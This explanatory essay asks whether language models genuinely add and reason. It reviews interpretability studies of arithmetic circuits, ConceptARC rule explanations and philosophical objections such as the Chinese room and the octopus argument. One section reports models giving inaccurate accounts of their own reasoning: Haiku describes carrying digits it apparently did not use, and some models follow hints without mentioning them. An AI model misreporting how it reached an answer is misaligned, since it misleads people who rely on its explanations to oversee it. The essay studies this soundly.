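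Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, reaches its answers (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorized this, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The researchers found activity that corresponded to Texas and replaced it with activity for California, taken from a question about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer, so Haiku must have been using the intermediate step. It also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

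### 36 plus 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons, the smallest working units of a network, often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku. It uses 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They diagrammed which features fed into which, then tested the diagrams by altering activity in Haiku itself.

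For 36 plus 59, they found two paths running side by side:

1. One path estimates the size. Features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would give the right answer.

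The second path does use a stored table, but it needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, to cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. People who learned addition at school have memorized much the same table.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts with no addition problem. In a list of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, the feature helped predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature adds last digits in general and isn't part of a memorized line about 36 and 59.

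The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they published the successes. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover a small fraction of what happens inside the model. The addition study therefore shows that Haiku has this mechanism, but not how often Haiku relies on it or how accurately Haiku adds. Outsiders can't repeat the work, because only Anthropic can see Claude's internal activity.

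### Adding by turning around a circle

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found the split between size and last digit in an older model. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 percent right, and then read off its most likely answer at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was often within 10 of the right one but seldom exact. For 15 plus 93, one later layer raised the probability of every even number, and another raised the probability of numbers ending in 8, the correct last digit.

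Fourier analysis breaks a pattern into waves that repeat at fixed intervals. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates even numbers from odd ones, and one that repeats every ten separates numbers by their last digit. A very long wave gives only a number's rough size. Zhou and colleagues found both long and short waves in the model's activity. The same network trained only on addition lacked the short waves and was less accurate. When it started with the number representations from a model pretrained on ordinary text, it got every test sum right.

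*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had extra training on sums. It proposes that each model represents a number by its position on four circles and a line, which together form a kind of helix. To add, the model moves around each circle by the first number and then by the second, like the hand of a clock.

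| Positions on the circle | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Final position | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The other circles help because positions on the largest circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with ten positions, neighboring answers are 36 degrees apart and easy to distinguish. The line separates 95 from 195.

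A network would store a position on a circle as a cosine and a sine, and could combine two turns, *a* and *b*, with a standard identity:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something like this, but they could not isolate the step. They have better evidence that the models use the circles. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with what the helix formula predicts for the right one. At the best layer, this raised support for the right answer 86 percent as much as pasting in GPT-J's own activity for the right number did. Using a formula without circles raised it 37 percent as much.

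### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion when they studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics" to do arithmetic, many simple rules that each favor certain answers, rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it gives a little support to every number in that range. Others respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because that number fits the most rules and gets the most support, though no single rule determines the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons to a type of rule, but they counted an overlap of only 60 percent as a match.

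They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply. The rules therefore contribute to the answers, and the models combine several for each problem.

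### Whether the accounts conflict

| Study | Models | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, after extra training on addition | Up to 260 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B, with all four operations |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | 0 to 99 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mainly two-digit numbers |

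Much of the disagreement is about how to describe what the neurons do. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the circle with two positions, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be using the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of the line and the four circles, which preserved about 75 percent of the accuracy those neurons contributed. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves are real but consider them only part of the mechanism, because many other rules build on them.

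The accounts differ on how the computation is organized. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe stages in GPT-J, in which layers 14 to 18 build a position for the sum and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Their evidence for a distinct representation of the sum favors stages, although many separate rules could together produce something similar. They also say the circles may be only one of several methods a model uses, and their evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models.

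None of these studies supports a claim about long numbers. The three studies of open models used only numbers that fit in a single token. A twelve-digit number takes several tokens, so the model also has to pass information between them.

### Sums a network has never seen

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small network from scratch so they could control which sums it saw. The network learned addition on a clock face with 59 hours. They removed about 30 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from the training data in every form, including versions with letters, such as "c = 1, c + 3".

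The network got 99.4 percent of a test set of pairs removed from its training data right, which a table of the training sums could not do. It used the same internal part to add whether the problem gave the numbers directly or through letters. When Exoo and colleagues ran that part alone, it got 99.94 percent of all pairs right. The network was tiny and had never been trained on ordinary text, so this doesn't show what GPT-J does. But its neurons followed waves like those in the larger models, so its results show that such a mechanism can let a network add pairs it hasn't seen.

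In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked inside Llama-3.3-70B to find the cause of a failure on grade-school word problems. They found that the model first drops the names and objects in the story, then selects the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. Probes could detect three of these stages but not the selection of operations. To locate that stage, the researchers copied the model's internal activity between problems that differed by a single operation.

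They then added irrelevant clauses, like the one about the five small kiwis, and traced the resulting mistakes to the model's choice of operations. Strengthening a small group of components that opposed the wrong choice corrected about half of the failures. The adjustment was the same for every problem, so it could not have supplied the answer to each one. In those cases, the model already had what it needed to solve the problem, but the extra clause interfered. The failures still count against a claim that the model solves word problems reliably, because choosing the operations is part of solving them.

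### Whether an unfamiliar method counts as adding

A critic can use the bag of heuristics to argue that a model gets sums right without being able to add. Someone who can add has one method that works for any two numbers, while a collection of narrow rules works only when enough of them happen to point to the right answer, with no guarantee that they always will. Nikankin and colleagues similarly contrast the heuristics with a true algorithm, and doubt that any single heuristic could cover all possible results.

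Millière and Rathkopf reply that an unfamiliar method may still be general. Their term for dismissing a model's competence because its mechanism differs from the human one is "mechanistic chauvinism". They would judge the competence by whether the method works across the range of cases the claim covers.

The reply is right that narrow rules can make up a general method. School addition is also made of narrow pieces, such as the memorized fact that 6 plus 9 is 15 and a rule for when to carry. It is general because the pieces together cover every case. An estimate and a last digit can likewise cover every sum in a range, as long as the estimate stays close enough. But the reply doesn't show that any particular set of rules covers every case, so that needs testing.

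Two kinds of result would be strong evidence that a model cannot add two-digit numbers. The first would show that the model has memorized whole sums. Disrupting the activity behind its answer to 36 + 59 would spoil that answer but not its answer to 36 + 58, and the model would fail on pairs missing from its training data. The second would show that the model uses rules that don't work for every sum. An evaluator would find sums for which the rules give the right answer too little support, predict that the model would fail on them, and confirm the failures by testing.

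Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant rules on average, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less support. Weak rules therefore explain the mistakes better than missing rules do. The difference was too small to predict which individual problems the model would get wrong.

A general method doesn't guarantee reliable answers either. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the same method to all three models they studied, yet Llama3.1-8B got 98 percent of two-digit sums right and GPT-J only 80.5 percent. GPT-J would fail a 95 percent standard even if it uses that method.

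In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that general and shallow mechanisms can exist in the same model, so researchers should ask which of them is doing a given task. Haiku's two routes from Dallas to Austin are an example. A critic can look for the mechanism responsible for the claimed ability. The objection that a model only multiplies matrices doesn't help with this, because it applies equally to every mechanism.

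### What the model says about its own method

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, so asking for one can't replace looking inside the model, though it is much easier. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced how it had computed that sum too, and found the same two paths as before and no carrying.

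Haiku learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add through a separate process during training. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. People have the same problem to some extent, since, as Anthropic points out, even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Neither Haiku's mistaken explanation nor a perfect description of carrying would therefore be evidence of whether it can add.

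*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats Haiku's explanation as incomplete because it left out the lookup features. That is too generous if Haiku never carried a digit, because the explanation then described a step that did not happen. But the tracing method misses much of a model's activity, so it can't completely rule out carrying.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of how the model reaches it. Barez and colleagues require, among other things, that the written steps affect the conclusion and that they leave out no important cause. An evaluator can check the first requirement by changing a written step. If a model writes out long addition and the evaluator changes a 5 to a 7 partway through, the final answer should change too.

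Models often fail to meet such requirements. Some follow a hint without mentioning it, and others write down a wrong intermediate result and then continue with the right one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. The written steps can't fully explain the model's answer, because anyone who followed them would get a different one.

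### Right answers from unintended rules

Explanations are more useful when researchers can check them against the answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues tried this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles simpler than those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Three models had to solve 480 puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. The models could run code and saw the grids as numbers that stood for colors. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people saw pictures.

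| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% |

Mitchell, who worked on the study, summarizes this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* as about 70 percent for the models and 90 percent for people. The human figure leaves out the 19 percent of correct answers whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those answers were based on the intended rule, the human figure would be 74 percent, about the same as for the models. That is unlikely, but the real gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

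In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their color, and remove the first two. The rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test. People couldn't have used it, because they saw no numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as text. They reply that others had treated high scores on text versions as evidence of humanlike abstraction, which the scores alone don't support. That reply is fair, but the comparison can't show that people would do better than the model with the same input.

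The stated rules matched the models' text-based grids in 92 to 98 percent of the cases the team could assess. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used the stated rule, because different methods can give the same answer. Carrying gives 95 for 36 plus 59, for example, but Haiku apparently got 95 without carrying. A match is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong. If an odd rule leads to one particular wrong grid and the model produces exactly that grid, the rule probably describes something about how the model got there.

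The rules also changed between attempts. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, only about 55 percent of its rules fell into the same category every time. A stated rule therefore describes one attempt, not a fixed strategy. Renumbering the colors would directly test whether a model relies on the order of the numbers or uses the objects, because only a model that relies on the order should then fail.

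Scores can also understate an ability. When given the puzzles as pictures, o3 got 29 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles. Many of its mistakes came from misreading the picture, such as getting the size of the grid wrong.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer open models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The model with the highest average, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the grids, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63 percent chance of solving each grid would get all ten right about 1 percent of the time. A rate near 24 percent therefore suggests that a model has reliable rules for some puzzles and poor ones for others.

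Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recoloring or moving them, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models may still have those concepts, since a solver has to know both which objects to change and how to change them. To test whether a model uses "inside", researchers could replace its activity for an object inside a shape with activity for one outside, and see whether the model then changes a different object.

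## Objections that no test result could settle

If a model solves new problems, ignores false cues and uses a general method, a critic who suspected memorization should accept that it has the ability. Other critics would still deny this on principle, because of what a language model is or how its developers made it. Philosophers and linguists have argued carefully for such objections, and van Duijn and colleagues described the field in October 2026 as deeply divided over whether models understand language.

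The best-known arguments are three thought experiments, about understanding, intelligence and meaning. These concepts all differ from getting sums right, so an evaluator has to check whether each argument affects a claim about arithmetic.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a person will say he didn't, and Schank's programs could draw the same kind of conclusion. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no computer could understand anything just by running a program.

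Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules identified the characters only by their shapes and told him which ones to hand out in response to those that came in. Without his knowing it, the incoming characters were stories and questions, and the ones he handed out were answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answered questions about English stories. Anyone outside would have found both sets of answers equally good, but he understood only the English stories. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, because it has nothing that he lacked.

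Searle argued that a better program would make no difference, because a person could follow any set of rules without understanding. He extended this to a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running the simulation by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, still without understanding Chinese. Because Searle's argument allows for perfect answers and any program, neither testing the answers nor studying the program could count against it.

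The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer assumes that a person has every ability that any part of him has, which isn't always true. A person's immune system can distinguish two strains of flu that the person can't. But Searle also pointed out that the only reason anyone had given for thinking the system understands was that its answers were good, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough.

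In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) considers the rule book in the Chinese room rather than the man. Someone outside could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. A finite book can't list infinitely many answers, so it must contain a method of adding. Choi defines knowing a subject as being able to give an unlimited range of correct answers from a description of fixed length, and concludes that rules for symbols are enough for meaning wherever answers can be correct or incorrect.

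Choi is right that whoever follows the book's rules really does add. But the conclusion about meaning depends on the definition, which Searle would reject. The definition also has the odd consequence that a circuit that correctly adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't count as knowing addition, because longer numbers would need a larger circuit.

Searle accepted that computers calculate. He wrote that a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print a 4 but has no idea that the symbol means the number four. His desk adding machine, he said, had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", which is the philosophers' term for being about something. Someone who accepts his argument can therefore agree that a model multiplies six-digit numbers correctly and by a general method.

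Searle also compared a computer simulation of understanding to a simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated adding machine gives real sums. The dispute is largely about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the thought experiment can't settle that.

Searle called the brain a machine and did not limit thinking to people. He left open whether something with a different chemistry, such as a Martian, could understand. He thought that depended on whether it had the same power as a brain to cause understanding. He called this an empirical question but gave no test for that power, so an evaluator has nothing to measure.

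### Block's stored conversations

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a typed conversation lasting an hour. The number of possible typed conversations of that length is enormous but finite. In his scenario, programmers list every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

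When a judge types a sentence, the machine just searches the list for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply. He compared it to a man who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

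Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. This rules out only one kind of processing. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours, and he said a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

One objection is that nobody could build the list, which Block roughly estimated would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That answer serves his purpose, but it doesn't help anyone who suspects that an actual language model works this way. Choi calculates that even a list of every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has only about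 10⁸⁰ atoms.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a stored list of replies to every possible conversation would need resources that grow exponentially with the conversation's length. An evaluator can therefore draw questions from a set too large for any list to hold, such as sums of twelve-digit numbers.

Block also described a more realistic machine, with a smaller store of replies and some simple tricks. He thought it might converse as well as most people, who get bored and lose track. Size alone doesn't rule out that a language model works this way, but testing the model on altered problems and studying its mechanism can provide evidence for or against it.

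Unlike Searle's argument, Block's therefore applies directly to arithmetic. It explains why someone might deny that a table of stored sums can add, even if all its answers are right. But it gives no reason to dismiss every model, because researchers can find out whether a model uses such a table. It becomes a refusal on principle only if a critic argues that, since any behavior could come from a list, no behavior is evidence of anything. The logical possibility of Block's machine is a very weak reason to believe that one exists. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) accepts that some behavioral tests couldn't tell such a machine from a real communicator, but denies that this makes behavioral tests useless.

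### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) asks what a system could learn from text alone, which the paper calls form. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. That intention is usually about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Understanding an expression means working out that intention.

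In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus can make small talk. When A describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything outside the messages, so it can't help her.

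Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They add that children don't learn a language just by hearing it, and cite a report that Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German. This is evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show what a different kind of learner could do with far more text.

Searle assumed that the answers from his room were perfect. Bender and Koller instead predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which is a claim an evaluator can check. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue the text five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that no model trained only to predict text could solve the problem.

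Later models of this kind can add. GPT-J got about 80 percent of two-digit sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, without extra training on sums. Those sums were in digits instead of words, but a system that couldn't learn arithmetic from text should have failed at both.

A defender could say that text containing sums and their answers is more than form. Bender and Koller say something similar about computer code that comes with tests listing inputs and correct outputs. They accept that a system could learn what the code means from these tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. But nobody equipped GPT-J to recognize sums. If ordinary text counts as more than form whenever a model learns something from it, the argument no longer applies to models trained on ordinary text.

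Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus could keep up its deception only by memorizing infinitely many messages and replies. This overlooks the possibility that it might learn a general method, just as a finite set of rules is enough to add any two numbers.

The octopus argument is stronger for understanding coconuts than for understanding addition. Text contains many examples of how numbers relate to one another, and grasping those relations is most of what it takes to understand addition. Reading about coconuts might teach the octopus that they grow on palms and have hard shells, but if it had never seen anything the text describes, it couldn't pick a coconut out from a row of objects. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

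Bender and Koller limit their conclusion to systems trained only on form. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or from interaction with people. Many current models train on images and on people's judgments of their answers, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. Searle, by contrast, argued that even giving a robot a camera would only supply more symbols to the man in the room.

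### Arguments from a model's origin or workings

The octopus argument is about how a system learned, and many shorter objections have a similar form. A critic points to a fact about a model's training or workings and concludes that its answers aren't evidence of the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues call these etiological arguments and sort them by two distinctions. The fact may concern how developers trained the model or how it produces its output. The critic may claim that the fact explains the behavior well enough without the ability, or that a system with that origin or those workings can't have the ability.

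| | Ability superfluous | Ability excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model reports conscious experiences because it trained on people's descriptions of theirs. | A model can't understand language because it never learned to talk by working out what other speakers meant. |
| **Workings** | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next token, so there is no need to suppose that it has beliefs. | A model can't feel pain because it only multiplies matrices, and pain requires a body. |

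A critic who says that a language model cannot have the ability has to prove both that the model lacks some feature and that nothing without that feature could have the ability. In the pain example, Grzankowski and colleagues accept that language models have no bodies, but point out that cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body.

In the language example, even the claim about the model is uncertain. Bender and three colleagues asserted in their 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write. Later training on human preferences could encourage this too. They offer this as a possibility, so researchers would have to look for such representations in a particular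 model.

### "It only predicts the next token"

The most common argument that an ability is superfluous starts from the fact that a language model predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues say that any argument of this kind has to meet two conditions:

1. **Competition:** accepting the critic's explanation means rejecting the one that credits the model with the ability.
2. **Better explanation:** the critic's explanation is the better of the two, for instance because it is simpler and leaves nothing out.

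A model may add by predicting tokens, so explaining its answer as token prediction doesn't show that it can't add. Suppose a student writes 95 as the answer to 36 plus 59. A neuroscientist could explain this by describing nerve cells and muscles, and a teacher could explain it by saying that the student added the numbers. The first explanation doesn't rule out the second, because the nerve cells may be how the student added. Some philosophers think that a complete physical explanation leaves nothing for a mental one to explain, but that would apply to the student too. A critic who accepts that the student added but denies that the model did has to explain why the first kind of explanation rules out the second in models but not in people.

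A model trained to predict text can also have the disputed ability. To predict what comes after "36 + 59 =", it has to produce the sum. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to draw a conclusion. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) also argues, "predicting the next token" describes the task and leaves open how the model does it. The model might recall a stored answer or use a method of adding. Recall would be an alternative explanation to adding, but a critic who proposes it needs evidence for it.

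The argument also fails the second condition. "It predicts the next token" is simpler than an explanation that mentions adding, but simplicity should decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. The model has predicted a token whether it answers 95 or 94, so no answer can raise or lower anyone's confidence in the simpler explanation. Saying that the model can add is riskier and more useful, because it implies that the model should also get 37 plus 59 right.

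A critic might reply that next-token prediction does imply that the model will fail when the wording changes. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this expected failure follows from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model that predicts tokens might match such patterns or might have a general method. A critic can still get a testable claim from the training, for example that a model will do worse when the right answer is a rare string of digits than when it is a common one. But test results would then decide the matter, and saying that the model "only" predicts the next token would add nothing to the objection.

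### The trouble with "just"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticize people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" or "just machines" without saying what the models lack. By the same reasoning, they argue, humans would be "just next-child producers", because evolution favors whatever leaves more descendants. A simple goal can produce a complicated system, so nobody concludes from this that humans can't think.

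They acknowledge that humans may have evolved in a richer environment than a collection of text. They don't mention that the analogy is also limited because the same process produced bacteria, which can't do arithmetic. Neither side can therefore use the goal that shaped a system to show whether the system can reason.

Hussain and colleagues add that developers train most current models not only to predict text but also on human feedback and automatic rewards for correct answers, although text prediction still took most of the data and computing in 2025. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the skeptics' answer that GPT 5.1, then the most successful GPT model, still completed text one token at a time, and that its "reasoning" was a feature built from token completion.

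Both sides of the dispute over calling a model a "next-token predictor" are right, because the phrase can describe either how the model learned or how it produces text. Training with rewards for correct answers changes how the model learns, but it still produces text one token at a time. This limits its abilities less than it may seem to. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the phrase accurate about the mechanism but misleading as a complete account. If the tokens are commands to other software and the model receives the results, it can choose actions by predicting tokens.

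The other dismissal, that a model is "just a machine", is valid if thinking is defined as something only humans do. Hussain and colleagues consider this definition unhelpful. Scientists once reserved emotion and self-awareness for humans, but later found it useful to apply the words to other animals. A milder version of the dismissal is that people too easily see minds in simple programs, so evidence that a machine thinks should have to be very strong. Hussain and colleagues think people are also prone to the opposite mistake of assuming that human thought is too special for anything else to have. A claim can still be tested against a high standard if the critic specifies how high it is.

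Hussain and colleagues exempt Searle, and Bender and Koller, from this criticism because those writers say what they think is missing. Other skeptics do too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that human thought develops through a body and shared practices, and treats this as a reason to deny that models reason as humans do. It also describes a warning from Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who call current AI systems "decoys" because researchers may mistake success on particular tasks for humanlike thought. Neither point implies that models can't reason in some other way.

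Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from the nature of rationality that language models don't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject this argument in *How LLMs Might Think*, but suggest that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association. That would matter more for the claim that a model reasons as people do than for the claim that it gets sums right.

### Words that name more than a skill

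It is sometimes correct to deny on principle that a model has an ability, because of what the word for that ability means. A model can't remember watching the 1969 Moon landing, though it may describe the landing better than anyone who watched it. Remembering an event in this sense requires having experienced it, so a perfect score on a history test would be irrelevant. Similarly, behaving as if in pain isn't enough to be in pain, because "pain" names an experience.

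The argument that training explains a model's output is a much stronger objection to claims of consciousness than to claims of reasoning. We would expect a model trained on many human descriptions of pain to be able to write that it is in pain whether or not it felt anything, so its training explains such a report without any pain. But suppose a model correctly adds pairs of twelve-digit numbers that appear nowhere in its training data. Training on other people's sums may explain how it acquired a method, but it could not keep getting new sums right without one, so the training explains the answers only by explaining how the model became able to add.

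Grzankowski and colleagues agree that the argument is more plausible for reports of conscious experience. Even there, it only weakens one kind of evidence. If a model would write "I am in pain" whether or not it was in pain, the sentence is almost no evidence for or against its being in pain.

Words such as "believe" and "understand" are harder, because people use them in both demanding and undemanding senses. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest an undemanding sense of belief, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work. In this sense, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and guides behavior as beliefs usually do. They argue that a model with such a state would have something genuinely mental, although human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness. In their view, people could say the model has beliefs as long as they made clear which sense they meant.

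"Understands multiplication" can mean that a system multiplies reliably, can explain why the method works and notices when an answer is impossible. Evaluators can test all of that. If someone uses the phrase to mean that the system also has a conscious grasp of what numbers are, the same tests can't establish it, and Searle may be right that no program is enough to produce it. But that objection applies only to the conscious grasp and gives no reason to expect the system to multiply incorrectly.

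## Tell evidence from principle and word the verdict

A single denial often combines a doubt that evidence could settle with an objection that evidence could not. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The same day, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could take responsibility for the proof or claim to understand it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct.

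The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the AI proof, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This evidence answered doubts about the proof's correctness as well as any check could, since no human proof is fully certain either. But someone who believes that a person must understand a proof and take responsibility for it can accept that this one is correct and still object.

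### Four questions about a denial

An evaluator can separate evidence from principle by asking:

1. What result would change the critic's mind?
2. Would the objection also count against people?
3. Does the disputed word name an outcome, a process or an experience?
4. Has the standard moved since the model passed the last test?

Evaluators should put these questions to their own denials too.

Some predictions sound testable but are too vague to refute. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues that settling open mathematical questions is hard for people and will remain hard for automated systems. AI systems then settled hundreds of these questions in 2026. A defender of the prediction could reply that most attempts failed, or that the hardest problems remain unsolved. To rule out such replies, the prediction needs a number, such as the share of a fixed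 list of problems that a system will solve with a given amount of computing.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard set a better example about a week before the Riemann announcement. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he posted four questions to ask about a formal proof. The first was whether the statement written in code means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language. The others were whether Lean runs the code without errors, whether the code really establishes the advertised result, and whether the proof takes advantage of a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step. A bad answer to any of them could have invalidated the proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) shows why the first question matters. If someone formalizes Fermat's last theorem but forgets to exclude zero, an AI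 system can produce a certified proof that the theorem is false.

Asking whether an objection would count against people exposes double standards. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Stevan Harnad's example of a pen pal. Harnad argued that if a lifetime of letters would convince you that a human pen pal had a mind, it would be arbitrary to deny that a machine that wrote the same letters had one just because it was a machine. Learning that it was a machine could still matter, because it might make another explanation more likely, for example that the model may have read millions of similar letters. But the critic then has to argue for that explanation.

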